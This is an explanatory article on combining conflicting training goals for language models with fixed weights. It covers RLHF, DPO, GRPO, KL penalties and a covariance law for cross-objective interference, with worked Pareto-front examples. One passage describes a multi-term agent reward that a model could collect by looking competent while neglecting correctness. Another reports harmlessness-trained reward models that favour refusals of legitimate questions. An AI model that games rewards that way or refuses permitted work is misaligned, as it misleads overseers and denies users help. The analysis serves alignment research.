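# Weighted sums of conflicting training objectives in AI alignment: how fixed weights trade goals off and which trade-offs they cannot reach

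## How several training goals become one number

A developer who trains a language model nearly always wants more than one thing from it. A chat assistant, for example, should help its users, refuse dangerous requests and keep its answers short. Training, however, works by improving one number. Developers usually get that number by measuring each goal, multiplying each measurement by a fixed weight and adding the results. Researchers call this a weighted sum, or linear scalarisation. It is easy to write and adds almost no computation. But when goals conflict, there can be compromises that the model could achieve but that no choice of weights will select.

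### Loss, reward and gradient descent

A loss is a number that measures how badly a model does at something, so smaller is better. A reward measures how well it does, so larger is better, and a minus sign turns either into the other. Both depend on the model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers (written together as θ) that fix its behaviour. Gradient descent lowers a loss in small steps. At each step the computer works out the gradient, which gives, for every parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose. It then moves all the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

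θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

The rule only makes sense if L is a single number. Two losses have two gradients, which may point in different directions, but each step can move the parameters in only one direction. If a step lowers the loss for unhelpful answers by 0.3 and raises the loss for harmful answers by 0.1, whether the model has improved depends on how much harm matters relative to help, which the two losses don't specify. Somebody has to decide how to combine the losses, and adding them is the simplest way.

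Such sums appear even in tasks that nobody thinks of as having several goals. In *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?* (2021), Degrave and Korshunova give the example of weight decay, a standard technique that adds a multiple of the sum of the squared parameters to the loss. They say developers usually choose the weight α by running gradient descent on loss₁ + α·loss₂, looking at the two resulting losses, then changing α and running it again. Each attempt takes 200 steps on their toy problem, but on a large language model it requires another training run.

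### Three ways to train on preferences and scores

A language model gives a probability to every possible response to a prompt. In this sense it is a policy, written π(y|x), where x is the prompt and y is the response. After training a model on a large body of text and on example answers, developers commonly continue training it with one of the following methods.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a second network, the reward model, to predict which response people will prefer. The reward model gives each response a score r(x, y). Because text comes in discrete pieces, no gradient runs from the score back through the words, so the training algorithm samples responses and makes the high-scoring ones likelier. A policy that maximises the score alone can drift into text on which the reward model is no longer accurate.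 Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, a charge for differing from the reference model, which is the model as it stood before this stage. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the quantity to maximise as

average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the reference model and the KL divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. A larger β holds the policy closer to π₀.

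Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the fact that the objective above has a known best policy, which multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving that relation for r gives the reward in terms of the policy: β·log(π/π₀), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In the usual model of human choice, the chance that people prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so the prompt term cancels. What remains is an ordinary loss for each pair of a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻:

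−log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)] )

where σ, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability. Gradient descent on this loss makes preferred responses likelier relative to rejected ones, and it pushes hardest on the pairs that the current policy ranks the wrong way round.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), compares a group of the policy's responses to the same prompt. Each response gets a reward, and its advantage is that reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of four answers to a maths problem are right and earn 1 while the other two earn 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. Because each response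 is compared only with others in its group, developers often sample many per prompt, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also notes. DeepSeek sampled 64. Some newer recipes, such as the one in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation.

### The weighted sum

With k objectives, each written as a loss L₁ to Lₖ, the weighted sum is

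L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₖLₖ

and with rewards, which training makes large, it is

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

The weights are non-negative and stay fixed throughout training. Together they form the weight vector (w₁, …, wₖ), which is called normalised when its entries add up to one. If every weight is positive, a model that achieves the best possible weighted sum is Pareto optimal, which means that it cannot improve on one objective without getting worse on another.

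The weights determine how much gain on one goal makes up for a loss on another. If accuracy has weight 0.5 and conciseness 0.25, the sum stays the same when the model loses two units of conciseness and gains one unit of accuracy. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, trained models to solve maths problems accurately, concisely and clearly, with a reward of 0 or 1 for each goal. Their "accuracy-focused" baseline weighted these goals 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so a correct answer that is neither concise nor clear scores 0.5, the same as a wrong answer that is both. Their "efficiency-focused" weights of 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375 give the wrong answer 0.75 and the correct one 0.25, a ranking of two individual answers that few people would endorse.

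*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a reward for AI agents that summed five terms. Correctness had weight 1, and the other four terms covered things such as citing evidence and avoiding needless cost. Those four added to the reward whether or not the answer was right. Looking like a good agent is often easier than being right, so a model could earn reward from the other terms while neglecting correctness. The engineers who used this reward still found that it shaped behaviour better than rewarding correctness alone, which is why people keep using weighted sums.

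*Magistral* (2025) is unusually clear about the reward weights used in training. The French company Mistral trained this reasoning model with GRPO on maths and code. A response that failed the format check scored zero and was not graded further. One that passed earned 0.1, plus 0.9 if the answer was correct and 0.1 if the reasoning and answer were in the same language as the problem. Responses close to the maximum length lost up to 0.1. A short, correct response in the problem's language therefore scored 1.1, and a wrong one that met the other criteria scored 0.2. Although correctness counted nine times as much as language, the language bonus was enough to stop most of the switching between languages, and performance on reasoning tasks held up. Presumably a small bonus was enough because keeping to one language barely reduces a model's accuracy.

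Different teams may choose different weights for the same terms. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had a model write a proof and then assess it. They gave weight 0.76 to the quality of the proof and 0.24 to the honesty of the self-assessment, then multiplied the sum by a format check. A worthless proof could still earn 0.24 if the model admitted it was worthless, but earned nothing if the model presented it as correct. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) reused most of that reward but set the weights to 1 and 0, which removed the self-assessment term. The resulting model was one of three in a system that scored 30 of 42 points at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, one point above the gold threshold.

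### Sums inside single-goal training

Training on a single reward model already involves a weighted sum, because of the KL penalty. Scoring high has weight 1, and staying close to the reference model has weight β. These two objectives usually conflict, since the policy has to change to score better.

InstructGPT, the model that OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), had a third term. After RLHF, OpenAI found that its models did worse than before on several public language tests, a loss it called an "alignment tax". To limit the damage it went on training the model to predict ordinary text from the original training data while the reinforcement learning was under way. The full objective was

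average [ r(x, y) − β log (π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) ] + γ · average [ log π(text) ]

The bracket on the left contains the score and the KL penalty for each response. The last term rewards the policy for giving high probability to the original text. OpenAI set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8. The terms have different scales and come from different data, so the gap between these weights does not mean that old skills mattered a thousand times more than closeness to the reference model.

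OpenAI also tried raising β instead of adding the third term. That cut the reward considerably and never fully restored the scores on SQuAD and DROP, two tests of reading comprehension, whereas a suitable γ reversed the losses on both with only a small drop in reward. The KL penalty keeps the model generally similar to an earlier one, but this did not fully preserve the particular skills these tests measure. Even with the third term, the InstructGPT models trailed GPT-3, the model they started from, on some of these tests and on translation.

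OpenAI's labellers also made a trade-off that no coefficient recorded. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted when a user asked for something harmful. OpenAI had its labellers put helpfulness first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A reward model fitted to such judgements has one output, which already reflects how the labellers weighed the goals.

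Several recent recipes set β to zero. Mistral dropped the penalty from *Magistral* because the policy moved far from the reference model regardless, and keeping a second copy of the model for comparison used more compute than the team thought justified. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, used zero for its reasoning stage and most of its coding stage. In both cases programs check the answers, so there is no learned reward model for the policy to exploit. The reasoning stage of *Rufus-Air* still includes another term. It rewards only correct answers, but subtracts a penalty from responses longer than the shortest correct one in their group, partly because long responses slow training.

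### Where the weights enter

Developers can apply weights at several points in training, and equal weights at different points need not give the same model.

The most literal reading of the formula puts the weights on the losses. In the DPO version described by Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, each objective has its own preference pairs and its own DPO loss, and the developer adds the losses with weights. Weighting the gradients instead gives the same result, since the gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients. OpenAI applied its γ this way, multiplying the gradients from ordinary text by 27.8 before adding them to the others. The difference matters once a method alters the gradients after computing them. Chen and colleagues add a correction to the weighted gradient, meant to help whichever objective the step would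 serve worst, and cap each objective's coefficient in that correction at the objective's own weight.

Weights on rewards take effect earlier, before the training algorithm computes advantages. In the baselines of Lu and colleagues, as in *Magistral*, each response gets one total reward, and the algorithm receives only that total. Two responses with the same total get the same advantage, even if one earned it for correctness and the other for brevity.

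Weighting rewards gives strong preferences more influence than weighting DPO losses does. Suppose people judging helpfulness prefer response A to response B 99% of the time, and people judging safety prefer B 60% of the time. With equal weights on the two DPO losses, the best policy reflects the average of the probabilities that A wins, 99% and 40%, which is about 70%. With equal weights on the two rewards, the policy reflects the average of the reward differences, which are 4.6 in favour of A and 0.4 in favour of B. That average is 2.1 in favour of A, which corresponds to a preference of about 89%.

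The least visible weights are the proportions of the training data. If a share p₁ of the examples concerns maths and a share p₂ concerns safety, the average loss over all of them is p₁L₁ + p₂L₂, which is a weighted sum even if nobody writes it as one. NVIDIA trained *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) in a single reinforcement learning stage on tasks that ranged from software engineering and maths to safety and chat, so the share of each kind of task acted as its weight. NVIDIA's stated reason for training the smaller *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) on many tasks together was that this helps to prevent the model from getting worse at individual tasks during training. With GRPO, these implicit weights also shift during training. When every response in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero, so a task that the model has mastered stops influencing the updates, however large its share of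 the data.

Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) describes weights at three of these points. In supervised training, the weight of a data source was the number of times the model went through it. In the later GRPO stage, accuracy had weight 8/13 and a penalty for repetitive text had weight 1/13. The loss also contained a KL penalty and a bonus for keeping the policy's outputs varied, each with coefficient 0.001. The Microsoft team found that it could tune the data proportions for maths and code separately, then combine them and keep the gains in both subjects, so the two goals hardly conflicted, at least in that setting.

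## What it means for two objectives to conflict

Researchers use "conflict" in at least three senses. Two goals can conflict in one sense but not in another, and a developer who confuses the senses may give up on a combination of qualities that the model could have had.

### Conflict at the optimum, in the gradients and among samples

Two objectives conflict at the optimum when no single model in the permitted class is best on both. To compare models, Chen and colleagues say that one dominates another if it is no worse on every loss and better on at least one. If some model is best on both objectives, its combination of loss values is the only Pareto-optimal one, and minimizing the weighted sum with any positive weights leads to it. If there is no such model, somebody has to choose a compromise.

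Gradient conflict depends on the model's current parameters. It occurs when the gradients of the two losses are more than 90 degrees apart, so that a small step down one gradient raises the other loss. Even then, a small step in some direction between the two descent directions lowers both losses, unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. Chen and colleagues call a model Pareto critical when no small step lowers every loss. Every Pareto-optimal model is Pareto critical, but training can also stop at a Pareto-critical point that is far from the best available.

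Whether objectives conflict among samples depends on the responses the model currently writes. Suppose it answers a prompt many times, and the answers with a high total score tend to score low on one objective. Training makes answers with a high total score more likely, so the model's score on that objective will fall.

Two objectives can have different optima even where their gradients agree. Suppose a model has one parameter θ, with losses L₁ = θ² and L₂ = (θ − 1)². L₁ is lowest at θ = 0 and L₂ at θ = 1, so the objectives conflict at the optimum. At θ = 5, though, decreasing θ reduces both losses. The gradients have opposite signs only when θ is between 0 and 1.

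With two parameters, losses can instead conflict locally even though the same point minimizes both. Let L₁ = a² and L₂ = (a + b)², and start from a = 1, b = −2, where both losses equal 1. The gradients are (2, 0) and (−2, −2), and their inner product is −4. Reducing a to 0.9 lowers L₁ to 0.81 but raises L₂ to 1.21. Yet both losses are zero at a = b = 0, and gradient descent on their plain sum gets there. *Beyond Compromise* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models can face a harder version, where one objective has to get worse for a while before training can reach a point that is better overall.

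Two objectives can also conflict in a model's current samples without conflicting at the optimum. For example, a model might currently write only long correct proofs and short wrong ones. Correctness and brevity then conflict across its samples, even if it could learn to write short correct proofs.

### The covariance law

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derived a formula that links conflict among samples to the effect of a training step. Take a single prompt, and let p(y) be the model's current probability of response y and s(y) the total score of that response. An idealised training step picks the new policy q that maximises

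average of s under q − (1/η) · KL(q ‖ p)

This has the same form as the RLHF objective, except that the penalty is for leaving the current policy instead of the reference model. A small η means a small step. The solution also has the form that Rafailov and colleagues used for DPO:

p⁺(y) = p(y) · exp(η s(y)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. For small η, exp(η s) is close to 1 + η s, and Z is close to 1 + η s̄, where s̄ is the average total score. Dividing gives

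p⁺(y) ≈ p(y) · [1 + η (s(y) − s̄)]

so a response gains probability if its total is above average and loses probability otherwise. To find what happens to objective m, multiply both sides by its reward rₘ(y) and add over all responses:

change in average rₘ ≈ η · [average(rₘ s) − average(rₘ) · average(s)] = η · Cov(rₘ, s)

The error is of order η². For a whole dataset, the covariance within each prompt is averaged over the prompts. With a weighted sum, the covariance splits into one term for each objective:

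Cov(rₘ, s) = Σⱼ wⱼ · Cov(rₘ, rⱼ)

The term with j = m is the objective's weight times the variance of its rewards, which is never negative. An objective can therefore fall only if its rewards are negatively correlated with another objective's, strongly enough to outweigh that term.

Suppose two objectives each have weight 0.5, their variances are 0.04 and 0.25, and their covariance is −0.08. Then

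Cov(r₁, s) = 0.5 · 0.04 + 0.5 · (−0.08) = −0.02

Cov(r₂, s) = 0.5 · (−0.08) + 0.5 · 0.25 = 0.085

Objective 1 falls by 0.02η and objective 2 rises by 0.085η, so the weighted total rises by 0.0325η. Anyone watching only the total would see steady progress. Objective 1 falls despite its equal weight because its scores vary less. This is one reason developers often standardise rewards before adding them.

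A different weight vector would have improved both objectives. In the same calculation with weight w on objective 1 and 1 − w on objective 2, both covariances are positive for any w between about 0.67 and 0.76. Such a range exists for any two objectives unless their correlation is exactly −1, just as some step improves both objectives unless their gradients are exactly opposed.

Real training differs from the idealised step. GRPO and similar algorithms clip their updates, so they ignore a response once its probability has moved too far in one step. Lu and Jiang prove that an objective that would improve without clipping still improves if clipping removes little enough of the update. The larger difference is that the idealised step adjusts each response's probability separately, while in a language model all responses to all prompts share the same parameters.

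### Why an objective can rise and then fall

The covariance depends on which responses the model currently samples, so its sign can change as training changes the model. This can happen with three possible responses but not with two. With two, the response with the higher total keeps gaining probability, so an objective that is higher for the other response falls at every step.

Suppose a model answers a maths problem in three ways, and accuracy, conciseness and clarity have equal weights. At first, 81% of its answers are rambling and wrong and score 0 in total. Another 18% are correct but long and muddled, and score 1/3. The last 1% are short, clear and wrong, and score 2/3. The average score is about 0.07, so correct answers score well above average and training makes them more likely. But the share of short wrong answers grows even faster, and the average keeps rising. When it reaches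 1/3, half the answers are correct. After that, correct answers score below average and their share falls back past 18% towards zero, even though the weights and each response's score have stayed the same.

If the model also gave a tiny probability to a correct, short and clear answer, with a total of 1, enough idealised steps would make the model favour that answer, and accuracy would recover. In practice, an algorithm can only reinforce responses it has sampled, and it may never sample that one.

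### Accuracy lost to brevity

Lu and Jiang looked for this kind of damage, which they call cross-objective interference, in real training runs. They counted a run as showing interference if one objective fell clearly from its peak while another improved. They tried nine ways of combining objectives. Five work on the rewards (a plain weighted sum, the dynamic weighting of Lu, Wang and colleagues, a Lagrangian method, smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation and PAMA), and four combine gradients (MGDA, GradNorm, Nash-MTL and FAMO). The main experiment used MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, with rewards between 0 and 1 for accuracy, conciseness and clarity.

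On two versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy peaked and then fell under nearly every method. With equal fixed weights on the base version, it peaked at 0.51 and ended at 0.36, while answers shrank to about 116 tokens (word pieces). On Qwen3-1.7B, trained the same way, the objectives interfered with each other only under the plain weighted sum. Most other methods improved all three objectives together, but PAMA failed to learn. Repeating the runs with GRPO gave much the same pattern.

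Larger models were not immune. Lu and Jiang trained five of them with dynamic weighting or the plain sum, on MATH-500 or on algebra problems:

| Model | Earlier accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.67 (peak) | 0.51 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.74 (start) | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 (start) | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek-7B-Chat | 0.23 (start) | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 0.31 (start) | 0.80 |
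| Qwen3-8B, algebra | 0.49 (start) | 0.95 |

The first four ended up with answers of about 100 tokens, which leaves little room for intermediate steps. Qwen3-8B's answers also got shorter, but only from about 1,900 tokens to 650. The conciseness reward probably made the problem worse, because it compared each response with the running average length of the model's own responses, so the standard for brevity got stricter as the answers got shorter.

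Reinforcement learning is unstable even with one objective, so Lu and Jiang also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter base model on each objective alone. When they trained it only for accuracy, its accuracy ended at 0.54, down 0.06 from its peak. In the matching run with all three objectives, accuracy fell 0.14 from its peak, so most of that drop came from training for the other two objectives as well. Training only for conciseness reduced accuracy to zero.

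Gradient conflict doesn't explain these results. On the three models where Lu and Jiang measured it, the angles between the objectives' gradients were mostly 90 degrees or less, and moved towards 90 as training went on. Checking only for opposing gradients would therefore have missed the problem.

The covariance law does better, but only in some cases. On IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, helpfulness had a negative covariance with the total on 42% of training prompts, and it fell by 0.04 while instruction-following gained 0.19. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the covariance of accuracy was about six times larger during the rapid early rise than on the plateau, as the law predicts. But on MATH-500, accuracy fell even though fewer than 1% of prompts had a negative covariance for it. The worst collapse came in news summarisation, where only 2% of prompts had a negative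 covariance, yet summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4 and their coverage of the article dropped from 0.24 to 0.05.

Lu and Jiang attribute the mismatch to the law describing only a single step. That can't be the whole explanation, because training is a series of single steps, and if each one raised accuracy, accuracy could not fall. The real steps must have differed from the idealised one. The most likely reason is shared parameters, because an update that shortens answers to one problem probably shortens all answers, including those that needed the length. Finite step sizes and differences between training and test problems may also have contributed.

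To explain why Qwen3 escaped, Lu and Jiang prove a separate result about when training can reach the best total score. The conditions are easier to meet when the model already gives the best response a good probability, and when the updates from that response's individual tokens reinforce one another. This fits the three-answer example, where the outcome depended on whether the model ever sampled a correct and concise answer. The explanation remains untested because checking the conditions would take too much computation for a large model.

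### Raising the weight of a struggling objective

Lu and Jiang's remedy, COVER, measures the covariance between each objective's rewards and the advantages that drive training at each update, and keeps a moving average. If an objective's average is below a target, COVER raises that objective's weight in proportion to the shortfall. It never lowers a weight, and while every objective meets its target, it behaves like an ordinary weighted sum.

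On the 1.5-billion-parameter base model, the highest target raised final accuracy from 0.36 to 0.44. By the end, accuracy had 74% of the total weight, up from a third, and answers averaged 189 tokens, compared with 116 in the runs with equal fixed weights. Targets within the covariance's usual range made no difference. The targets that did make a difference were so high that the covariance never reached them, so COVER raised accuracy's weight at every step. With such targets, COVER is more like a schedule that steadily favours accuracy than a method that responds to problems during training.

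COVER also reduced the fall in the pass rate on a programming task from 0.14 to 0.09, but conciseness again got worse. It did not help with the collapsed summaries, even though coverage ended with 68% of the weight, because most of the collapse happened before the weight had risen much. Its best result was on Qwen3-1.7B, where accuracy fell by 0.04 from its peak instead of 0.20. On Qwen2.5-7B, only a low target helped reliably. Lu and Jiang acknowledge that COVER protects one objective by making another worse and does not improve the trade-off itself.

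### Do helpfulness and harmlessness conflict by nature?

The standard example of conflicting objectives is helpfulness and harmlessness. Chen and colleagues describe the two as often anti-correlated, and their preference data as often disjoint or noisy. Some conflict is surely inherent. If a user asks for working instructions for a nerve agent, a helpful answer would also be harmful. Most requests are not like this, however, and *Prioritization First, Principles Second* (2025) argues that the relationship is not zero-sum. Recent measurements suggest that much of the conflict seen in training comes from the data and from how developers score responses.

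Tan and colleagues trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B on one goal at a time, then scored them with reward models and with a separate language model, DeepSeek-V3.2. By the reward models' scores, the conflict was severe. One version scored −0.35 for helpfulness and 1.12 for harmlessness, and the other scored 1.91 and −1.23. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave the first version 3.57 for helpfulness and 8.71 for harmlessness, and the second 5.79 and 8.47, so by its scores the second was far more helpful and almost as harmless.

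Tan and colleagues also trained a single model for both goals, which the judge scored at 5.71 and 9.28. It was nearly as helpful as the more helpful specialist and more harmless than either, so the goals hardly conflicted at the optimum on the judge's scale. On the reward models' scale, its harmlessness was only 0.18, far below the more harmless specialist's 1.12. Training uses the reward models, so it can run into a conflict that exists mainly between two imperfect measurements.

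In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models on a widely used preference dataset. Some were specialists, trained on only the helpful half or only the harmless half, and others were mixed models, trained on both. On helpfulness tests, the mixed models also made only 57% of the correct judgements that at least one specialist had made. On harmlessness tests, the figure was 62%. Nearly half of the neurons that mattered for one goal also mattered for the other. When they copied the activity of these shared neurons into a mixed model, activity from helpfulness specialists pushed the model in the opposite direction to activity from harmlessness specialists.

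The trouble seems to have started with the harmless-only models, which had apparently learned to prefer refusals and unhelpful replies. That preference conflicts with helpfulness far more than harmlessness requires. On questions that a model ought to answer, they ranked the answer above the refusal just 6% of the time. On easy comparisons between ordinary chat responses, they picked the better one 18% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The same preference may also explain why they scored 74%, against 23% for the helpful-only models, on a set of comparisons designed to test whether judges are misled by superficially good answers. A dislike of helpful-looking answers would be an advantage there.

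Other results suggest mild conflict or none. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) represents each goal as a direction in parameter space, which developers can add to a model in varying amounts. The helpful and harmless directions were moderately similar, and the trade-off between the goals was small, though strengthening one did not reliably improve the other. In Lu and Jiang's own safety experiment, a model that already scored 0.999 for harmlessness kept that score while its helpfulness rose from 0.39 to 0.72.

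Even if poor data causes much of the conflict, discarding every pair of responses on which the goals disagree can make the model worse, because some of those pairs carry useful information. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) reported this in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*. Two goals may rank a reckless answer and a curt refusal in opposite orders, while a careful answer would satisfy both. Vu and colleagues kept these pairs available and chose which labels to collect according to how much the model was likely to learn from each. With 1,800 labels on Qwen3.5-9B, this gave an average reward for helpfulness and harmlessness of 10.72, compared with 9.37 when labels were chosen at random. The reward on the worse of the two goals was 6.74, compared with 5.43.

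## The Pareto front and the point a weighted sum selects

When two objectives conflict at the optimum, the developer has to choose a compromise and can express it with a weight vector. Plotting the two losses against each other shows which compromise a given weight vector leads to.

### Dominance and the front

Suppose a developer plots every permitted model as a point, with its loss L₁ on the horizontal axis and L₂ on the vertical axis. These points form the achievable set, and good models lie towards the lower left. As before, one point dominates another if it is no worse on either loss and better on at least one. The points that no other point dominates are Pareto optimal and make up the Pareto front.

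De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder (2026), in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization*, describe the same test geometrically, using the quadrant that extends down and to the left from a point, including its edges. The point is Pareto optimal if the quadrant contains no other achievable point. It is weakly Pareto optimal if the inside of the quadrant contains no achievable point, even if the edges contain others, which means that no model beats it on both losses.

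A weakly Pareto optimal model can be worse than necessary on one loss. Suppose the lowest harm that any model can achieve is 1, and two models achieve it, one with a length loss of 1 and the other with a length loss of 3. The second model is weakly Pareto optimal because no model has lower harm, so none can be better on both losses. Yet the first model gives shorter responses with the same harm.

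These ideas are much older than machine learning. Geoffrion's *Proper Efficiency and the Theory of Vector Maximization* (1967), a RAND Corporation memorandum published as a journal article the next year, notes that economists, game theorists and statisticians already used the concept under names such as efficiency, admissibility and noninferiority. MathWorks, which makes MATLAB, traces noninferiority to Zadeh's *Optimality and non-scalar-valued performance criteria* (1963).

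### What makes a front convex

The front is convex if the achievable set, together with every point that is worse than some point in it, forms a convex set. For losses, the added points fill in everything above and to the right of the achievable set. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. De Weer and colleagues define convexity of the front in essentially the same way.

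A convex front for losses bulges towards the lower left. For rewards, worse points lie below and to the left, so a convex front bulges towards the upper right. Many people would call that curve concave, and Geoffrion, who maximises, accordingly assumes concave functions. We can avoid the confusion by calling a front convex if the set is convex once the worse points are filled in, because negating losses to get rewards doesn't change whether that set is convex.

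The Pareto front is convex whenever the losses are convex functions of the parameters and the set of permitted parameters is convex. A neural network's losses are not convex in its parameters, so this guarantee does not apply to language models. Their fronts may still be convex, because a front's convexity depends only on which combinations of losses the models can achieve.

### Positive weights and zero weights

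It takes only two lines to prove that the minimiser of a weighted sum is Pareto optimal when every weight is positive:

Suppose model A has the smallest sum w₁L₁ + … + wₖLₖ, and some model B dominates A.

Then no term wᵢLᵢ is larger for B and at least one is smaller, so B has a smaller sum than A, which is a contradiction.

The proof holds for a front of any shape, but it requires A to have the smallest weighted sum of all the permitted models, which training a neural network doesn't guarantee.

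The proof fails if a weight is zero, because B's only advantage may be on the objective with that weight, and then A and B have the same sum. The minimiser is then guaranteed to be weakly Pareto optimal, but not necessarily Pareto optimal. For example, when Moshkov and colleagues gave honest self-assessment a weight of zero, two models with equally good proofs tied on the reward even if only one assessed its proofs honestly. If there is no tie, the minimiser is Pareto optimal despite the zero weight. A developer who expects ties can break them by giving the neglected objective a very small positive weight.

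### A front that weights can reach

The one-parameter model from the discussion of conflict, with x in place of θ, is simple enough to solve completely:

L₁ = x², L₂ = (1 − x)², with x between 0 and 1

As x rises from 0 to 1, the point (L₁, L₂) moves from (0, 1) to (1, 0) along the curve L₂ = (1 − √L₁)². L₁ rises and L₂ falls throughout, so no point dominates another and the whole curve is the front. The front is convex, although the achievable set is only this curve and so is not a convex set. No model achieves (0.5, 0.5), the midpoint between the two ends, but that point belongs to the filled-in region because it is worse than (0.25, 0.25), which x = 0.5 achieves.

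With weight w on L₁ and 1 − w on L₂, the sum is

w x² + (1 − w)(1 − x)²

Its derivative is 2wx − 2(1 − w)(1 − x), which is zero when x = 1 − w. The second derivative is 2, so this is the minimum. The slope of the front at any x is the derivative of L₂ divided by that of L₁, or −(1 − x)/x. At x = 1 − w this equals −w/(1 − w), which is minus the ratio of the weights.

| Weight on L₁ | Weight on L₂ | Best x | L₁ | L₂ | Slope of the front |
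|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.04 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −1 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.64 | −4 |

As w goes from 0 to 1, x goes from 1 to 0, so the developer can reach every trade-off on this front. But the weights are poor predictors of the losses. With four times as much weight on L₁ as on L₂, L₁ ends up sixteen times smaller than L₂. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) warn engineers that they can't expect to double a power plant's output by doubling the reward for power. The weights do fix the rate at which one loss trades against the other at the selected point.

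### The supporting line

All points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ = c, with slope −w₁/w₂. Reducing c moves the line towards the lower left without changing its slope. At the smallest possible c, the line just touches the achievable set, and the model at the point of contact minimises the sum. This line is called a supporting line because the whole set lies on one side of it. In the worked example, it is tangent to the front, so the slopes in the table match the weights.

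If the front is convex, the converse also holds, so every weakly Pareto-optimal point P minimises some weighted sum with non-negative weights. The filled-in region contains nothing strictly below and to the left of P, because otherwise some model would beat P on both losses. The region and the inside of the quadrant below and to the left of P are therefore convex sets that don't overlap, and a straight line can always separate two such sets. The line has to pass through P, where the sets meet. It can't slope upwards, because the region includes points directly above P and directly to its right, and an upward line would put these on opposite sides. The line therefore slopes downwards or is horizontal or vertical, and in each case it corresponds to non-negative weights for which nothing in the region has a smaller weighted sum than P. With three objectives, a plane separates the sets in the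 same way.

Vertical and horizontal lines correspond to a zero weight. In the worked example they occur at the ends of the front: the model at x = 0 is best only when L₁ has all the weight. Geoffrion thought that missing such points should not bother anyone. Moving from x = 0 to x = 0.01 raises L₁ by 0.0001 and lowers L₂ by 0.0199, so the fall is 199 times the rise, and smaller steps give even better ratios. Anyone who cares about L₂ at all would take one of these steps. Geoffrion called a point properly efficient if there is a limit to how favourable such trades can be, and proved that positive weights always select properly efficient points. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, for instance, no change to the selected model can improve L₂ by more than four units for each unit it adds to L₁. If the losses and the set of permitted models are convex, positive weights can also select every properly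 efficient point.

Training isn't guaranteed to find a point just because some weights make it optimal. If the front is a straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0), equal weights give every point on it the same weighted sum, and any other weights select one of the ends. A developer who wanted the middle would have to use equal weights, and even then training would reach it only by luck.

The weighted gradients cancel at any minimum of a smooth weighted sum that isn't on the boundary of the permitted parameters, but they can also cancel at points that aren't minima. Emmerich and Deutz (2025), in *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making*, illustrate this with a rectangle that should have a large area and a small perimeter. With a weight of 0.5 on each goal, the quantity to minimise is half the perimeter minus half the area. The gradients cancel for a 2-by-2 square, which is Pareto optimal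 because no other rectangle with that perimeter has as large an area. But the quantity is 2 for this square and only 1.5 for a 1-by-1 or a 3-by-3 square, and gradient descent would move away from the 2-by-2 square after the slightest change in size. The front here is not convex, and the 2-by-2 square is an unsupported point, which means that no choice of weights makes it the best.

### What a fixed exchange rate assumes

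The exchange rate is the same everywhere because the lines are straight. If L₁ measures harm and L₂ unhelpfulness, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 make one more unit of harm count as much as four more units of unhelpfulness, no matter how much harm there already is.

Whether a constant exchange rate is reasonable depends on what the loss measures. If L₁ is the number of answers that injure someone, a constant rate is easy to defend, since the hundredth victim suffers as much as the first. It is harder to defend if a company's staff can deal with ten dangerous answers a week but not with a thousand. And if L₁ comes from a learned reward model, there may be no reason to think that one point matters equally at both ends of its scale.

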